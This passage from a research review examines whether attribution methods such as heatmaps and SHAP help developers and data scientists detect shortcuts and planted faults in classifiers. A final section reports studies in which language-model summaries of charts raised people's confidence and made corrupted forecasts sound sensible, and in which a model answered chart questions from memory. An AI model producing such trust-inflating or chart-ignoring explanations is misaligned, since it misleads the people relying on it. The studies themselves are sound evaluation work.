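The change is large for such a small group, but the design favoured the explanations. All the students saw them second, so some may have worked out the answer by looking at the photographs for longer. The experiment didn't include a reliable classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether the explanations lower trust in bad models or in all models. Before seeing any explanation, 12 students had already thought of snow, because two of the ten predictions made it almost obvious.

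A developer would rarely get such a helpful set of examples, as Idahl and colleagues show with a less obvious flaw. They removed every negative review containing the word "movie" from a collection of film reviews. A classifier trained on the rest learned to treat the word as a sign of praise, and its accuracy on test reviews containing it fell to 47.5%, about the level of chance. Yet fewer than 3.3% of the reviews contained the word, so a developer who reads explanations for ten random reviews has about a 70% chance of never seeing it. She would have to read about 70 explanations to have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once.

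### A flaw that the predictions do not reveal

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of flaw. They planted a shortcut by placing all birds against a sky background and all dogs against a bamboo forest. They also flipped 10% of the training labels for one model, reset the weights of another, and tested others on images unlike their training data.

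The model learned the intended shortcut and could sort pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them into "bird" and "dog" with 97% accuracy. The researchers compared heatmaps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that attributes the prediction entirely to the background. They used structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. All 15 scored at least 0.78 against a looser ideal map, but the researchers had weighted that map by each method's own heatmap of the empty background, so the score partly compares a method with itself. Even by the stricter comparison, most methods highlighted the background.

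The methods were less useful for the other flaws. When a training image had the wrong label, its heatmap looked much the same as the one from a model that had learned the right label, with similarities of 0.73 to 0.99. Some methods, including guided backpropagation, which alters the gradients as they pass back through the network, gave nearly the same picture after the researchers reset the network's upper layers. A developer would learn very little about the model from such a picture.

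Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs, the predicted breeds and heatmaps from one of three methods. They rated how likely they were to recommend each model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
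| Shortcut in the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels in training | 1 | 2 | 1 |

By median rating, testers firmly rejected the models with wrong labels, reset weights or unfamiliar breeds, and the main reason they gave was that the predictions were wrong. They were less certain about the model that relied on a shortcut. Most of them said the heatmap had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound model's.

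The testers relied on explanations least when they performed best. This may be partly because anyone can judge a dog photograph. Adebayo and colleagues note that people might use heatmaps differently on a task they know nothing about, where they could not check the predictions themselves.

### Suspected and unsuspected signals

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took up the problem of finding a signal hidden in an unfamiliar kind of image, which testers in the previous study did not have to do. They imagine an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag.

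They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted one of three signals in a single class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, from which the model estimates bone age, the class was children before puberty. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they calculated a spurious score:

$$\text{SC}_j = P\big(\text{class with signal} = j \,\big|\, \text{class without signal} \neq j\big)$$

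Here $j$ is the class that carried the signal in training. The researchers add the signal to images that lack it and that the model does not assign to class $j$. The score is the fraction of these predictions that switch to $j$. If pasting the tag onto 100 such X-rays moves 90 of them into the pre-puberty class, the score is 0.9. The researchers call a model spurious if its score exceeds 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal only if its score stays below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. Because the score is measured by changing the inputs across a whole dataset, it does not depend on any attribution.

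With flawed and sound models in hand, they compared heatmaps in three ways:

- **Known signal.** On images with the signal, how closely does the flawed model's heatmap match an ideal one that highlights only the signal? A high score is good.
- **Unknown signal.** On images without the signal, how similar are the heatmaps of the flawed and sound models? A high score is bad, because the flawed model would look normal.
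- **False alarm.** On images with the signal, how similar is the sound model's heatmap to the flawed model's, or to the ideal one? A high score is bad, because a sound model would look flawed.

The scores are again structural similarities. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. For the tag on hand X-rays, they were:

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
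|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (flawed model's map) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm (ideal map) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The methods found a tag that was present in the image, with known-signal scores of 0.47 to 0.76 for knees and 0.71 to 0.88 for dogs. But a highlighted tag doesn't prove that the model relies on it. As the last row shows, heatmaps for the sound model also highlighted the tag, even though that model ignored it. On the dog photographs, plain gradients matched the ideal map better for the sound model (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A developer who sees a highlighted tag still has to remove it and run the model again to check whether the model uses it.

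Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second row that the methods do not reveal an unknown signal. The scores directly support this only for guided backpropagation. The other three methods scored between 0.32 and 0.42 across the three datasets, which is roughly weak similarity on the paper's scale, so the heatmaps of flawed and sound models did differ. That difference is of little use to the engineer, because she has no sound version of her model to compare with, and a heatmap of an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight the tag. We would also need to know how much the heatmaps of two sound models differ before treating a score of 0.37 as a sign of a flaw.

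The stripes gave similar results to the tag. The blur was harder to detect, and all four methods performed poorly on it even when the researchers knew it was there.

The researchers also tested two kinds of explanation that don't score pixels. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's output is to a concept that the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them, but not the blur, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. The other method ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. Given an image with the signal, it ranked more training images with the signal near the top. With both methods, the user first has to choose the right concept or image.

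### Whether people rejected the flawed model

The 2022 study included an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They rated dog-breed classifiers for deployment on the same five-point scale. Adebayo and colleagues warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. They also added a control condition in which people saw only the predictions. The median ratings were:

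| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None (control) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave the flawed model a 3, while the control group gave it a 4. A 3 is still well above a rating that would stop a deployment. SmoothGrad and TCAV left the sound model's rating at 4, but influential examples lowered it as much as they lowered the flawed model's, so they seem to have made people more cautious but no better at telling the two models apart.

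The warning helped only the people who used TCAV, whose median rating of the flawed model fell to 2. It did not change the median rating among people who used SmoothGrad, even though the heatmaps could highlight the planted signal. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, and the control group rated the flawed model above the sound one after the warning, which looks like noise.

The study's practical lesson is that an attribution can help a developer confirm a visible signal she already suspects, but will rarely help her discover one she doesn't. Adebayo and colleagues advise computing attributions on inputs that contain the suspected signal, for the class it is linked to. The husky experiment happened to meet these conditions. Snow was easy to see, it appeared in the photographs on display, and many students already suspected it because of the two mistakes.

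### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable result in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* by replacing the person with a second classifier. This classifier receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a flawed or a sound model. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

For each planted signal, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 flawed and 100 sound models. The judge learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind and then faced explanations from the remaining 30 of each. The images were simple computer-generated shapes, and the signals were a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole picture. In theory, the judge's lowest possible loss, measured in bits, is

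$$1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of the two groups. It is 0 if both groups produce the same distribution of explanations and 1 if their explanations never overlap. The trained judges were not good enough for their loss to estimate this reliably, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the judge scored between 0.72 and 0.83 on a dataset of flat shapes and between 0.99 and 1.00 on a dataset of three-dimensional scenes. On the second dataset, the judge was almost always right even about images that had no planted signal and belonged to unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that would help a person. The two groups of models had different training data, so the judge may have been detecting some by-product of that difference rather than reliance on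 the planted signal.

This is consistent with the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues. Cardozo and colleagues measured whether an explanation contains information about the flaw, while the earlier study measured whether people can use that information. Their judge was also trained on labelled explanations from 70 models with exactly the same flaw. No developer has that advantage, because building such a training set requires already knowing what to look for.

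Cardozo and colleagues also found a weakness in the 2022 study's similarity measures. When they replaced the heatmaps with pure noise, the known-signal score was still 0.965, against 1.000 for a perfect heatmap. The judge's accuracy dropped to 0.51, which shows the failure much more clearly. The criticism may matter less for X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues measured almost no similarity between random images of the size they used.

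### Shortcuts in text

A planted flaw is easier to score in text, because the tester knows exactly which tokens carry it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol for text classifiers. The tester inserts artificial tokens into part of the training data so that they determine the label, trains a model, and verifies that the model uses them. The tester then computes attributions and counts how often the shortcut tokens rank highest. Some planted rules depend on a single token, others on a combination or on the order of two tokens.

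Bastings and colleagues applied the protocol to two types of network and several families of attribution methods. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on the simplest shortcuts, and no method was best everywhere. Adebayo and colleagues summarise the results as showing that success depended on the task, the signal and other properties of the dataset. Bastings and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model. If integrated gradients worked on someone else's sentiment classifier, a developer has little reason to expect that it will work on her own.

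A token inserted at random is also easy to notice without any explanation. In one dataset that Idahl and colleagues examined, earlier researchers had inserted the word "text" into positive film reviews and "video" into negative ones. This left ungrammatical sentences that anyone reading a few of the reviews would probably notice. Idahl and colleagues' own "movie" flaw avoids this problem because every remaining review is real.

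### Newer audits of image classifiers

More recent work tries to replace human visual inspection with a score calculated over a whole test set. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares three models. The first is the model under audit. The second predicts the same label but was trained on data balanced for a suspected attribute, such as sex. The third predicts the attribute itself.

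For every test image, OSCAR computes a heatmap from each model, divides it into blocks and ranks the blocks by importance. It then takes each block's median rank across the images and calculates how strongly the audited model's rankings correlate with the attribute model's, after removing whatever each shares with the balanced model. A high correlation suggests that the audited model uses the regions that reveal the attribute.

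Achara and colleagues planted the association themselves. In the training data for faces, all but 50 of the 10,000 images showed either a blond woman or a man who was not blond. They did the same for sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and for sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, as far as the data allowed. The test sets contained 1,000 faces, 1,000 X-rays and scans from 502 people. The correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. When the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces, so the score responds to the strength of the shortcut.

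The tester has to name the attribute beforehand and have labels for it, so OSCAR tests for a shortcut she already suspects. With those labels, she could detect the problem without a heatmap by comparing accuracy across groups. One of the flawed face classifiers, for example, was right only 20.8% of the time in its worst group. OSCAR adds an estimate of where in the image the shortcut lies, which is valuable when people cannot see the cue, as with sex in a brain scan.

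The evidence that it finds the right place is mixed. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the implicated regions inside that face classifier and increased that of task-related ones. Worst-group accuracy rose to 74.8%, while shuffled maps left it at about 21%. On chest X-rays, the same treatment raised worst-group accuracy by about four points for one network and lowered it by about one point for another.

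In a follow-up, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) sorted images into groups with similar shortcut patterns. They again planted known associations, in five datasets with 1,000 or 2,000 test images each, and masked an eighth of each image. Covering the regions linked to the real task usually hurt accuracy more than covering random ones, but covering the supposed shortcut regions had weak and inconsistent effects. On bird photographs with planted backgrounds, covering them widened the gap between the best and worst groups. The gap should have narrowed if the maps had captured the whole shortcut, but the mask may have left too much of the background visible.

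*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers classifiers that read an image and a text together, such as an X-ray and a doctor's report. Its method, counterfactual modality attribution, searches for small, realistic edits to the image and text that change the prediction. It then runs the model on all four combinations of original and edited inputs. Suppose the model's score for its original prediction is 1 with both parts edited, 4 with only the image restored, 2 with only the text restored, and 7 with both restored. Restoring the image alone adds 3, and restoring the text alone adds 1. The full rise is 6, so the remaining 2 is a joint effect of image and text. Unlike a Shapley value, the method keeps this joint effect separate. It flags an input for review if the three contributions are unusual compared with those of a reference set, and the reviewer can then see from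 the edit what changed the prediction.

Hasić and colleagues planted a corner marker in pictures of digits, a telltale line in the accompanying text, and a hospital marker in chest X-rays. They did not give the search the locations of these flaws. At one threshold, the method flagged every case of an image shortcut and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. Its edits overlapped closely with the planted image markers.

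These figures come from only 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, and the researchers then dropped shortcut cases in which the model had not followed the shortcut. With no false alarms in 15 sound inputs, the true rate could still be as high as 18%, and with none in 10 it could be as high as 26%. An existing method, InterSHAP, also separated the two kinds of input almost perfectly, so the new method's main benefit is that it shows where the shortcut is.

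The flaws were also rare by design, affecting 2% of the digit inputs and 6% of the X-ray studies. The method detects unusual inputs, and a rare shortcut makes an input look unusual. Hasić and colleagues warn that a common shortcut may go unnoticed. If half of all scans carried a hospital tag and the model relied on it every time, that reliance would be normal for the model, and the method might flag nothing.

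*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) essentially automates an intervention check. The tester lists concepts in words, such as "smiling" or "eyeglasses". A model that links images with text finds the 50 pictures that best match each concept and locates the concept in them. The software then hides the patches that show the concept and records how much the classifier's output changes. The paper's main evaluation did not involve a planted flaw.

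Tokas and colleagues tested their method on 52 pairs of class and concept for faces and 2,060 for everyday scenes. Its scores had rank correlations with their reference scores of between 0.42 and 0.62 for faces, where older methods reached at most 0.32, and between 0.26 and 0.34 for scenes. But the method and the reference scores both rely on hiding the concept and measuring the change, and they acknowledge that this similarity might favour their method. If a black patch over the mouth changes a prediction just because the picture looks strange, both procedures could count that as reliance on smiling.

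A long list of concepts makes the developer less dependent on guessing the flaw in advance. In a further test, Tokas and colleagues gave the software 79 object names and ran it on ten captioning models. In nine of the ten, "tie" was among the 20 objects that pushed captions most strongly towards male words, a result a tester could get without having suspected ties. The list still has to include the relevant concept, and the method cannot handle anything that has no location in the image, such as lighting.

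### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws tend to be stronger than the ones a developer is likely to meet. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) counted a model as flawed only if its spurious score was above 0.85 and as sound only if it was below 0.1, and they excluded models in between. A natural shortcut might change 30% of predictions, or matter only when the real evidence is weak, and the study gives no detection rate for such cases.

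Many planted signals also sit in one place, while natural ones may be spread out. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner, which may leave traces all over an image. Of the signals they planted, the blur was the most similar to this, and the methods struggled with it. Idahl and colleagues note that a planted signal must be strong enough for the model to learn but natural enough to go unnoticed in the raw data, which makes these tests hard to design.

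Researchers checked that the sound models in these experiments ignored the planted signals (the tag, the stripes and the blur), but such a model could still rely on some other shortcut in the original X-rays. If its heatmap highlights an odd corner of the image, we can't tell from the experiment whether the method made an error or found a real shortcut.

Planted-flaw tests also don't show how common flaws are, which a stakeholder needs to know to judge how much to trust a clean result. Suppose a check catches 70% of flawed models and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. If one in ten of a company's models is flawed, about 4% of those that pass the check will be flawed. If half of its models are flawed, the share rises to about 27%, even though the check's error rates are the same.

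A developer can test her own procedure by planting a flaw. She could add a visible tag to one class in a copy of her training data, train a second model on it, and ask a colleague who doesn't know about the tag to run the usual check. If the colleague misses the tag, a chart that shows no problem with the real model is weak evidence to show a validator. If the colleague finds it, she has evidence that the procedure can detect a visible tag of that strength, but she would need separate tests for fainter or more diffuse signals.

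## Studies of data scientists using the tools

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on working data scientists, but planted faults in tabular data instead of tags on images. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what goes wrong in their daily work. They then created a dataset containing the six problems that came up and watched eleven data scientists examine it with an interpretability tool.

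### Six planted problems

The models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Six participants used the generalized additive model from InterpretML, and five used SHAP charts of LightGBM, a tree-based model. Both models were right about 90% of the time on test data. Each participant got a printed tutorial and a notebook containing the data, the model and the charts. They then answered ten questions, six of which were about the planted problems. Kaur and colleagues counted a problem as found if the participant expressed any confusion or suspicion, or asked for more testing.

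| Problem | What the researchers did | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed age to 38, the average, for 10% of people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Changes over time | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employment three different labels | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included education twice, under two names | 3 of 11 |
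| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model using explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

On average, each participant found 2.5 of the six problems. This average overstates how useful the charts were, because the two problems that most people found hardly require a chart. One of them was that data from 1994 may be out of date. For the other four problems, the eleven participants noticed the fault in 11 of 44 possible cases, although each question named the feature that contained it.

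The missing-values problem imitates the common shortcut of filling gaps in the data with the average. The gaps occurred only among high earners. Suppose a dataset contains 250 real 38-year-olds, of whom 80 earn over $50,000, and filling the gaps assigns that age to another 250 people, all high earners. The share of high earners at age 38 jumps from 32% to 66%, while the shares at 37 and 39 barely change. The model learns the jump, and its chart for age shows a spike at 38. Once in use, the model would overestimate the incomes of people who really are 38.

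Seven of the eleven participants raised no concern about this. One noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive effect and wrote: "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test, reported that it "says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!", and rated their confidence at 7 out of 7. That test could not have exposed the problem because it used the same faulty data. SHAP had described the model correctly, and the model had learned a pattern that was in the table. Only knowledge from outside the table, such as that incomes don't jump at 38 and fall back at 39, could have shown that something was wrong.

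Kaur and colleagues describe most of their participants as over-using the tools by taking the charts at face value instead of investigating further. Several trusted a tool because it was popular, and one reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two participants under-used the tools. One of them lost faith in SHAP after failing to work out how it calculated its scores. This participant also noticed that the charts had different axis ranges. Many others missed this and misjudged how much each feature contributed. Participants nevertheless rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

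### Scrambled charts and the decision to deploy

Eleven people are too few for comparing tools, so Kaur and colleagues followed up with a survey of 197 people who had machine-learning experience. It used the same data and models, but respondents saw prepared results and could not explore for themselves. Roughly half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts on which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important.

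| Outcome | Additive model compared with SHAP | Scrambled charts compared with real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in reading the charts | Higher | No clear difference |
| Confidence in understanding the charts | Higher | No clear difference |
| Mental effort | Lower | No clear difference |
| Confidence that the explanations are reasonable | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Confidence that the model is reasonable | Lower, but only with scrambled charts | Lower |
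| Rating of readiness to deploy | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The additive model's charts were easier to read, and people who used them were quicker to doubt the model when the charts were nonsense. Nori and Jenkins, who helped create InterpretML, co-wrote the paper, but the team registered these comparisons before analysing the data, which makes a biased selection of results less likely. The two groups looked at different underlying models, so the study compared models and charts together, not charts alone.

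Scrambling the names lowered people's confidence in the model, but they still rated the nonsensical explanations about as reasonable as the real ones and considered the model about as ready to deploy. Across all four groups, 14.2% gave a neutral deployment rating and 18.3% a low one, so about two-thirds thought the model was ready.

Most people who gave high ratings relied on intuition. One compared the performance figures with past experience and was willing to deploy the model and see what happened. Others made up explanations to fit the chart. A respondent who had seen scrambled SHAP charts listed college education, a full-time private-sector job, being married and being white as signs of a high income, and concluded that this "makes actual sense". Another, who had seen the real charts, thought the model was right to link widowhood with higher earnings because widowed people often inherit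 assets, but an inheritance would not explain higher earnings.

Kaur and colleagues also asked respondents how they would convince a customer that the model should or should not be deployed. Some of those who had relied on intuition would ask the customer to trust their judgement. Those who had made up a story would show the customer the charts and tell the same story. Respondents who had suspicions or wanted more tests tended to argue against deployment. In the first two cases, the customer receives no evidence beyond what had persuaded the data scientist. A customer could be given a convincing explanation of a scrambled chart and have no way of knowing it was scrambled.

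Few respondents could have corrected the explanation if a customer had questioned it. When Kaur and colleagues asked what the scores on the charts meant, only 5.6% described them accurately for charts of single predictions, and 1.9% did so for the other two kinds. About half did not understand the charts at all, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the labels in the data.

Experience helped a little. In an unplanned analysis, people who had used machine learning for longer, and people who read the charts more accurately, gave lower deployment ratings. Kaur and colleagues call the link between experience and lower confidence strong, but the correlations are only −0.27 for confidence in the model and −0.17 for confidence in the explanations, so experience accounts for about 7% and 3% of the variation. One respondent with two months' experience worried about the spike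 in the late thirties, while another with four years' experience looked at scrambled charts and said they "don't see any red flags".

### A repeat of the study at a bank

*Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), a master's thesis at the Dutch bank ING, repeated the notebook study with ten data scientists and a set of credit records. Baghele avoided the census data because SHAP and InterpretML both use it in their examples, so participants might have recognised the changes. He created a spike in the same way, by filling missing values with the average among good borrowers only, and nine of the ten participants noticed it. They did much worse on the other issues. Two noticed that one feature appeared twice, and one noticed the duplicate categories. On average, participants found about two of the seven issues.

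These participants were far more reluctant to deploy, with an average rating of 2.85 out of 7. Their reasons included the model's low accuracy, charts they couldn't follow, and the lack of information on how the features were correlated, so their reluctance doesn't necessarily mean that they had found the faults. Four of the ten wanted to ask colleagues on the business side whether the explanations made sense. None cited a tool's popularity as a reason to trust it.

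Baghele reports more under-use than over-use, the reverse of what Kaur and colleagues found, but the difference may lie more in how the studies label behaviour than in what participants did. Baghele counts noticing an oddity without pursuing it as under-use. One of his participants wondered aloud why the curve jumped, then rated the explanation 7 out of 7 both for being understandable and for being reasonable. This is much like the "not sure why" answer about age 38, which Kaur and colleagues present as over-use. In both cases, the fault would have stayed in the model. Because both studies count merely noticing a problem as a success, at most nine out of ten would have gone on to fix the spike, and the real number could be much lower.

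### Experts and novices

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, studied whether skill changes how people use these tools. The team includes Kaur, so the work is not fully independent of the 2020 study. They watched 12 experts and 11 novices use SHAP on a model that predicted which Titanic passengers survived. Participants thought aloud as they explored a notebook, where they could write their own code. They then answered ten multiple-choice questions. Sessions lasted a little over an hour.

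The experts started with the purpose of the data and formed hypotheses, such as whether a passenger's cabin was related to ticket class. They tested these with their own plots and code, and used SHAP as one more check. The novices went quickly to the SHAP charts and built their account of the data and the model from them. One explained the survival of passengers with expensive tickets by guessing that they had more lifeboats. Another misremembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, and decided that the chart for an individual prediction fitted this. Women in fact survived at a much higher rate, as a third novice read from the charts and as a simple count of survivors by sex would have shown.

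The experts' approach was closer to a proper check, in which people form an expectation before looking at the chart. But many experts stopped looking at the charts once they had formed an early impression. One said, "once I look at explanations I try to justify it against my intuition".

Novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%, and both groups rated their confidence at about 6 out of 7. Naqvi and colleagues attributed the gap more to working style than to ability. Novices studied every chart closely and spent 12.1% of the session on the SHAP tutorial. Experts spent 8.7% on it and tended to examine one chart of each kind and skim the rest. This explanation is plausible, particularly because many of the questions tested whether people could read the charts.

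The gap itself may be due to chance. It amounts to less than one question out of ten, and scores within each group had a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{16.4^2}{11} + \frac{17.3^2}{12}} \approx 7.0$$

percentage points, which is larger than the gap of 6.7. A 95% confidence interval runs from experts being about 8 points better to novices being about 21 points better. To detect a true gap of this size reliably, a study would need roughly 100 people in each group.

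It is also unclear how well the labels "expert" and "novice" fit the participants. Naqvi and colleagues planned to count anyone who scored at least 67% on a test of AI literacy as an expert, and to use interviews to correct the rare cases in which the score was misleading. But in their list of participants, seven of the eleven novices scored above that threshold and one expert scored 45%. Half of the experts had been in their jobs for 15 months or less. The interviews may well have been a better guide than the test. In a first round of recruitment, most of the people with high scores turned out to know much less than their scores suggested and were using generative AI during the session, so the researchers discarded that round and recruited again. Still, the comparison between experts and novices depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of who was an expert.

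Some charts showed signs that the model had been fitted too closely to a few unusual passengers. Most worryingly, several experts blamed SHAP for this and took it as another reason to ignore the tool. Only two recognised that the fault lay in the data or the model and that they could use SHAP to find it. The others dismissed a useful warning, because developers want attributions to look odd when something is wrong.

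SHAP can produce misleading scores, so their suspicion had some basis, but they could have tested it. To test the spike in the credit data, one of Baghele's participants wanted to remove the records behind it, refit the model, and see how the curve changed. If the spike disappears, those records caused it. If it remains, the developer can compare the model's predictions on either side of it to check whether the model behaves as the curve shows.

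### Confirmation bias and over-trust

People show confirmation bias when they interpret new evidence as support for what they already believe. Naqvi and colleagues saw something like it in experts who kept their first intuition and discounted charts that did not fit. Kaur and colleagues mostly saw people accept the chart first and then look for reasons to believe it, as the novices did in the later study. An expert who is sure that a feature is harmless may dismiss a chart that shows otherwise, while a novice may accept a harmful feature because the chart ranks it highly.

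Neither study measured confirmation bias directly. That would require showing people some charts that match their stated expectations and others that contradict them, then comparing how closely they examine each kind. The scrambled charts, which came closest to this test, lowered people's confidence in the model. This suggests that people respond to evidence that contradicts common sense, even if they don't act on it.

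The 2020 study gives stronger evidence of over-trust because the researchers knew what was wrong with the data and could count who missed it. Naqvi and colleagues describe novices over-relying on SHAP and experts under-using it, but they planted no faults, so their study can't show which group would catch more of them. In the larger survey, people with more experience read the charts more accurately. The 2026 study's opposite ranking is too uncertain to contradict this. Adebayo and colleagues saw that people were reluctant to reject bad image classifiers too, so the problem isn't limited to tabular data.

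Naqvi and colleagues suggest having novices and experts record their readings of a chart separately before they discuss them. A novice might report an oddity that an expert would have overlooked, and the expert could test it against the data. The researchers only observed people working alone, so nobody yet knows whether such pairs would find more faults.

### Language models that read the charts

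A language model could explain attribution charts in words to people who misread them. Researchers tested this in several studies in 2025 and 2026, but none involved data scientists searching for a planted fault.

Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of seven charts, including SHAP and LIME plots. They showed 128 people recruited online the charts with and without this text. On five-point scales, the text raised their ratings of their own understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust in the prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

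Truss and colleagues asked people whether they understood the model but did not test their understanding, and they did not compare sound models with faulty ones. They also told GPT-5.6 Sol to include any relevant accuracy improvements and to end by saying how the chart helps users. The text for a heatmap of a circuit board, for example, mentioned that heatmaps had raised the share of defects inspectors detected from 82% to 93%. Reading about that improvement could make someone trust the model more without helping them understand the heatmap.

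Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) measured performance in *Quality Without Usefulness*, but with language models in place of human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote summaries of SHAP scores for a model that forecasts a household's weekly electricity use. The same two models then judged how large the forecasting error was likely to be. They had the SHAP scores and accuracy figures whether or not they saw a summary, and chose the right size band 39.2% of the time with the summary and 41.7% without it.

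In another experiment, the judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a summary, 3.95 with the correct one, and 3.90 with a summary written for a different week. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence whatever its content. The differences are small, and the rise with the wrong summary narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Their last experiment is closer to a developer's check. They corrupted the figures for past electricity use, making winter weeks look low and summer weeks look high, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges flagged 30% of the corrupted cases without summaries, but only 15% with them. The summaries accurately described SHAP scores calculated from corrupted inputs, which made a bad forecast sound sensible. Some of Kaur's participants similarly came up with their own reasons for the spike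 at 38. People might respond differently from these judges, and newer models might write more critical summaries.

A developer can also question an assistant instead of reading a fixed summary. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested conversational explanations with 306 people who decided on loan applications with a model's advice. Some saw SHAP and other explanations on a dashboard, and others got them through a conversation. Both groups relied too heavily on the model, and using a language model to run the conversation made this worse. The paper suggests that interactive explanations may give people an inflated sense of how well they understand the model. Participants were deciding on individual loans, so the study does not show whether a developer who questions an assistant about a suspected fault would be similarly misled.

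An assistant may be able to give a plausible answer without using the chart. *See or Recall* (2025) removed the charts from a set of questions about charts, and a language model still answered a significant portion correctly. For example, it gave the range of oil prices in 2015 from what it already knew about the economy. An assistant reading a chart of the census model could likewise say that education and age matter because they usually do, even if the chart shows otherwise. A developer could test for this by scrambling the feature names, as Kaur and colleagues did, and checking whether the assistant's explanation changes and whether it warns her that the chart looks wrong.

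### What a one-hour task can show

In an hour-long session with planted faults, researchers know the right answer and can hear how participants reach theirs, which is rarely possible in daily work. The sessions are good evidence that data scientists can misread the scores even with a chart and a short tutorial. Some of the misreading may fade with practice, since Naqvi and colleagues noticed that novices became more accurate with the complicated charts during a single session.

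The sessions are a poor guide to how many faults data scientists catch in their own projects. They might catch more there, because people who have worked with a dataset for months know what the columns mean and can ask whoever collected the data. Kaur's eleven participants rated their familiarity with the census data at 2 out of 7. Baghele points out that learning a dataset and debugging a model take days or weeks, and some of his participants hadn't read the tutorial or the data description before they began.

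But the true rate could also be lower. Kaur and Baghele both asked participants about the faulty features by name, while a developer with 200 features has to decide which curves to examine. Participants also knew that researchers were watching them and would ask about the charts, which probably made them more careful than they would be on a routine project.

The deployment ratings are even harder to apply to real decisions. A respondent who rates an imaginary model 6 out of 7 has no customer to answer to and no colleague who will review the choice. At a company, a validator might block the model, or a team might deploy it to meet a deadline. The results may apply best to reviewers who receive an unfamiliar model and have little time to examine it. To get results that apply to developers, researchers would need to follow teams for months and record which faults the teams found with the tools,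 which they found by other means, and which they discovered only after deployment.

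## Reports of wrong reliance found and repaired during development

Without such long-term records, the closest evidence is published reports on single models. Each of the four reports below describes a model that worked differently from what someone expected, an explanation that revealed the difference, and a test of that finding. Only the pneumonia project changed its plans for real patients as a result. In the other three reports, researchers diagnosed models they had no plans to use, so these reports provide more evidence about finding wrong reliance than about repairing it.

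### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

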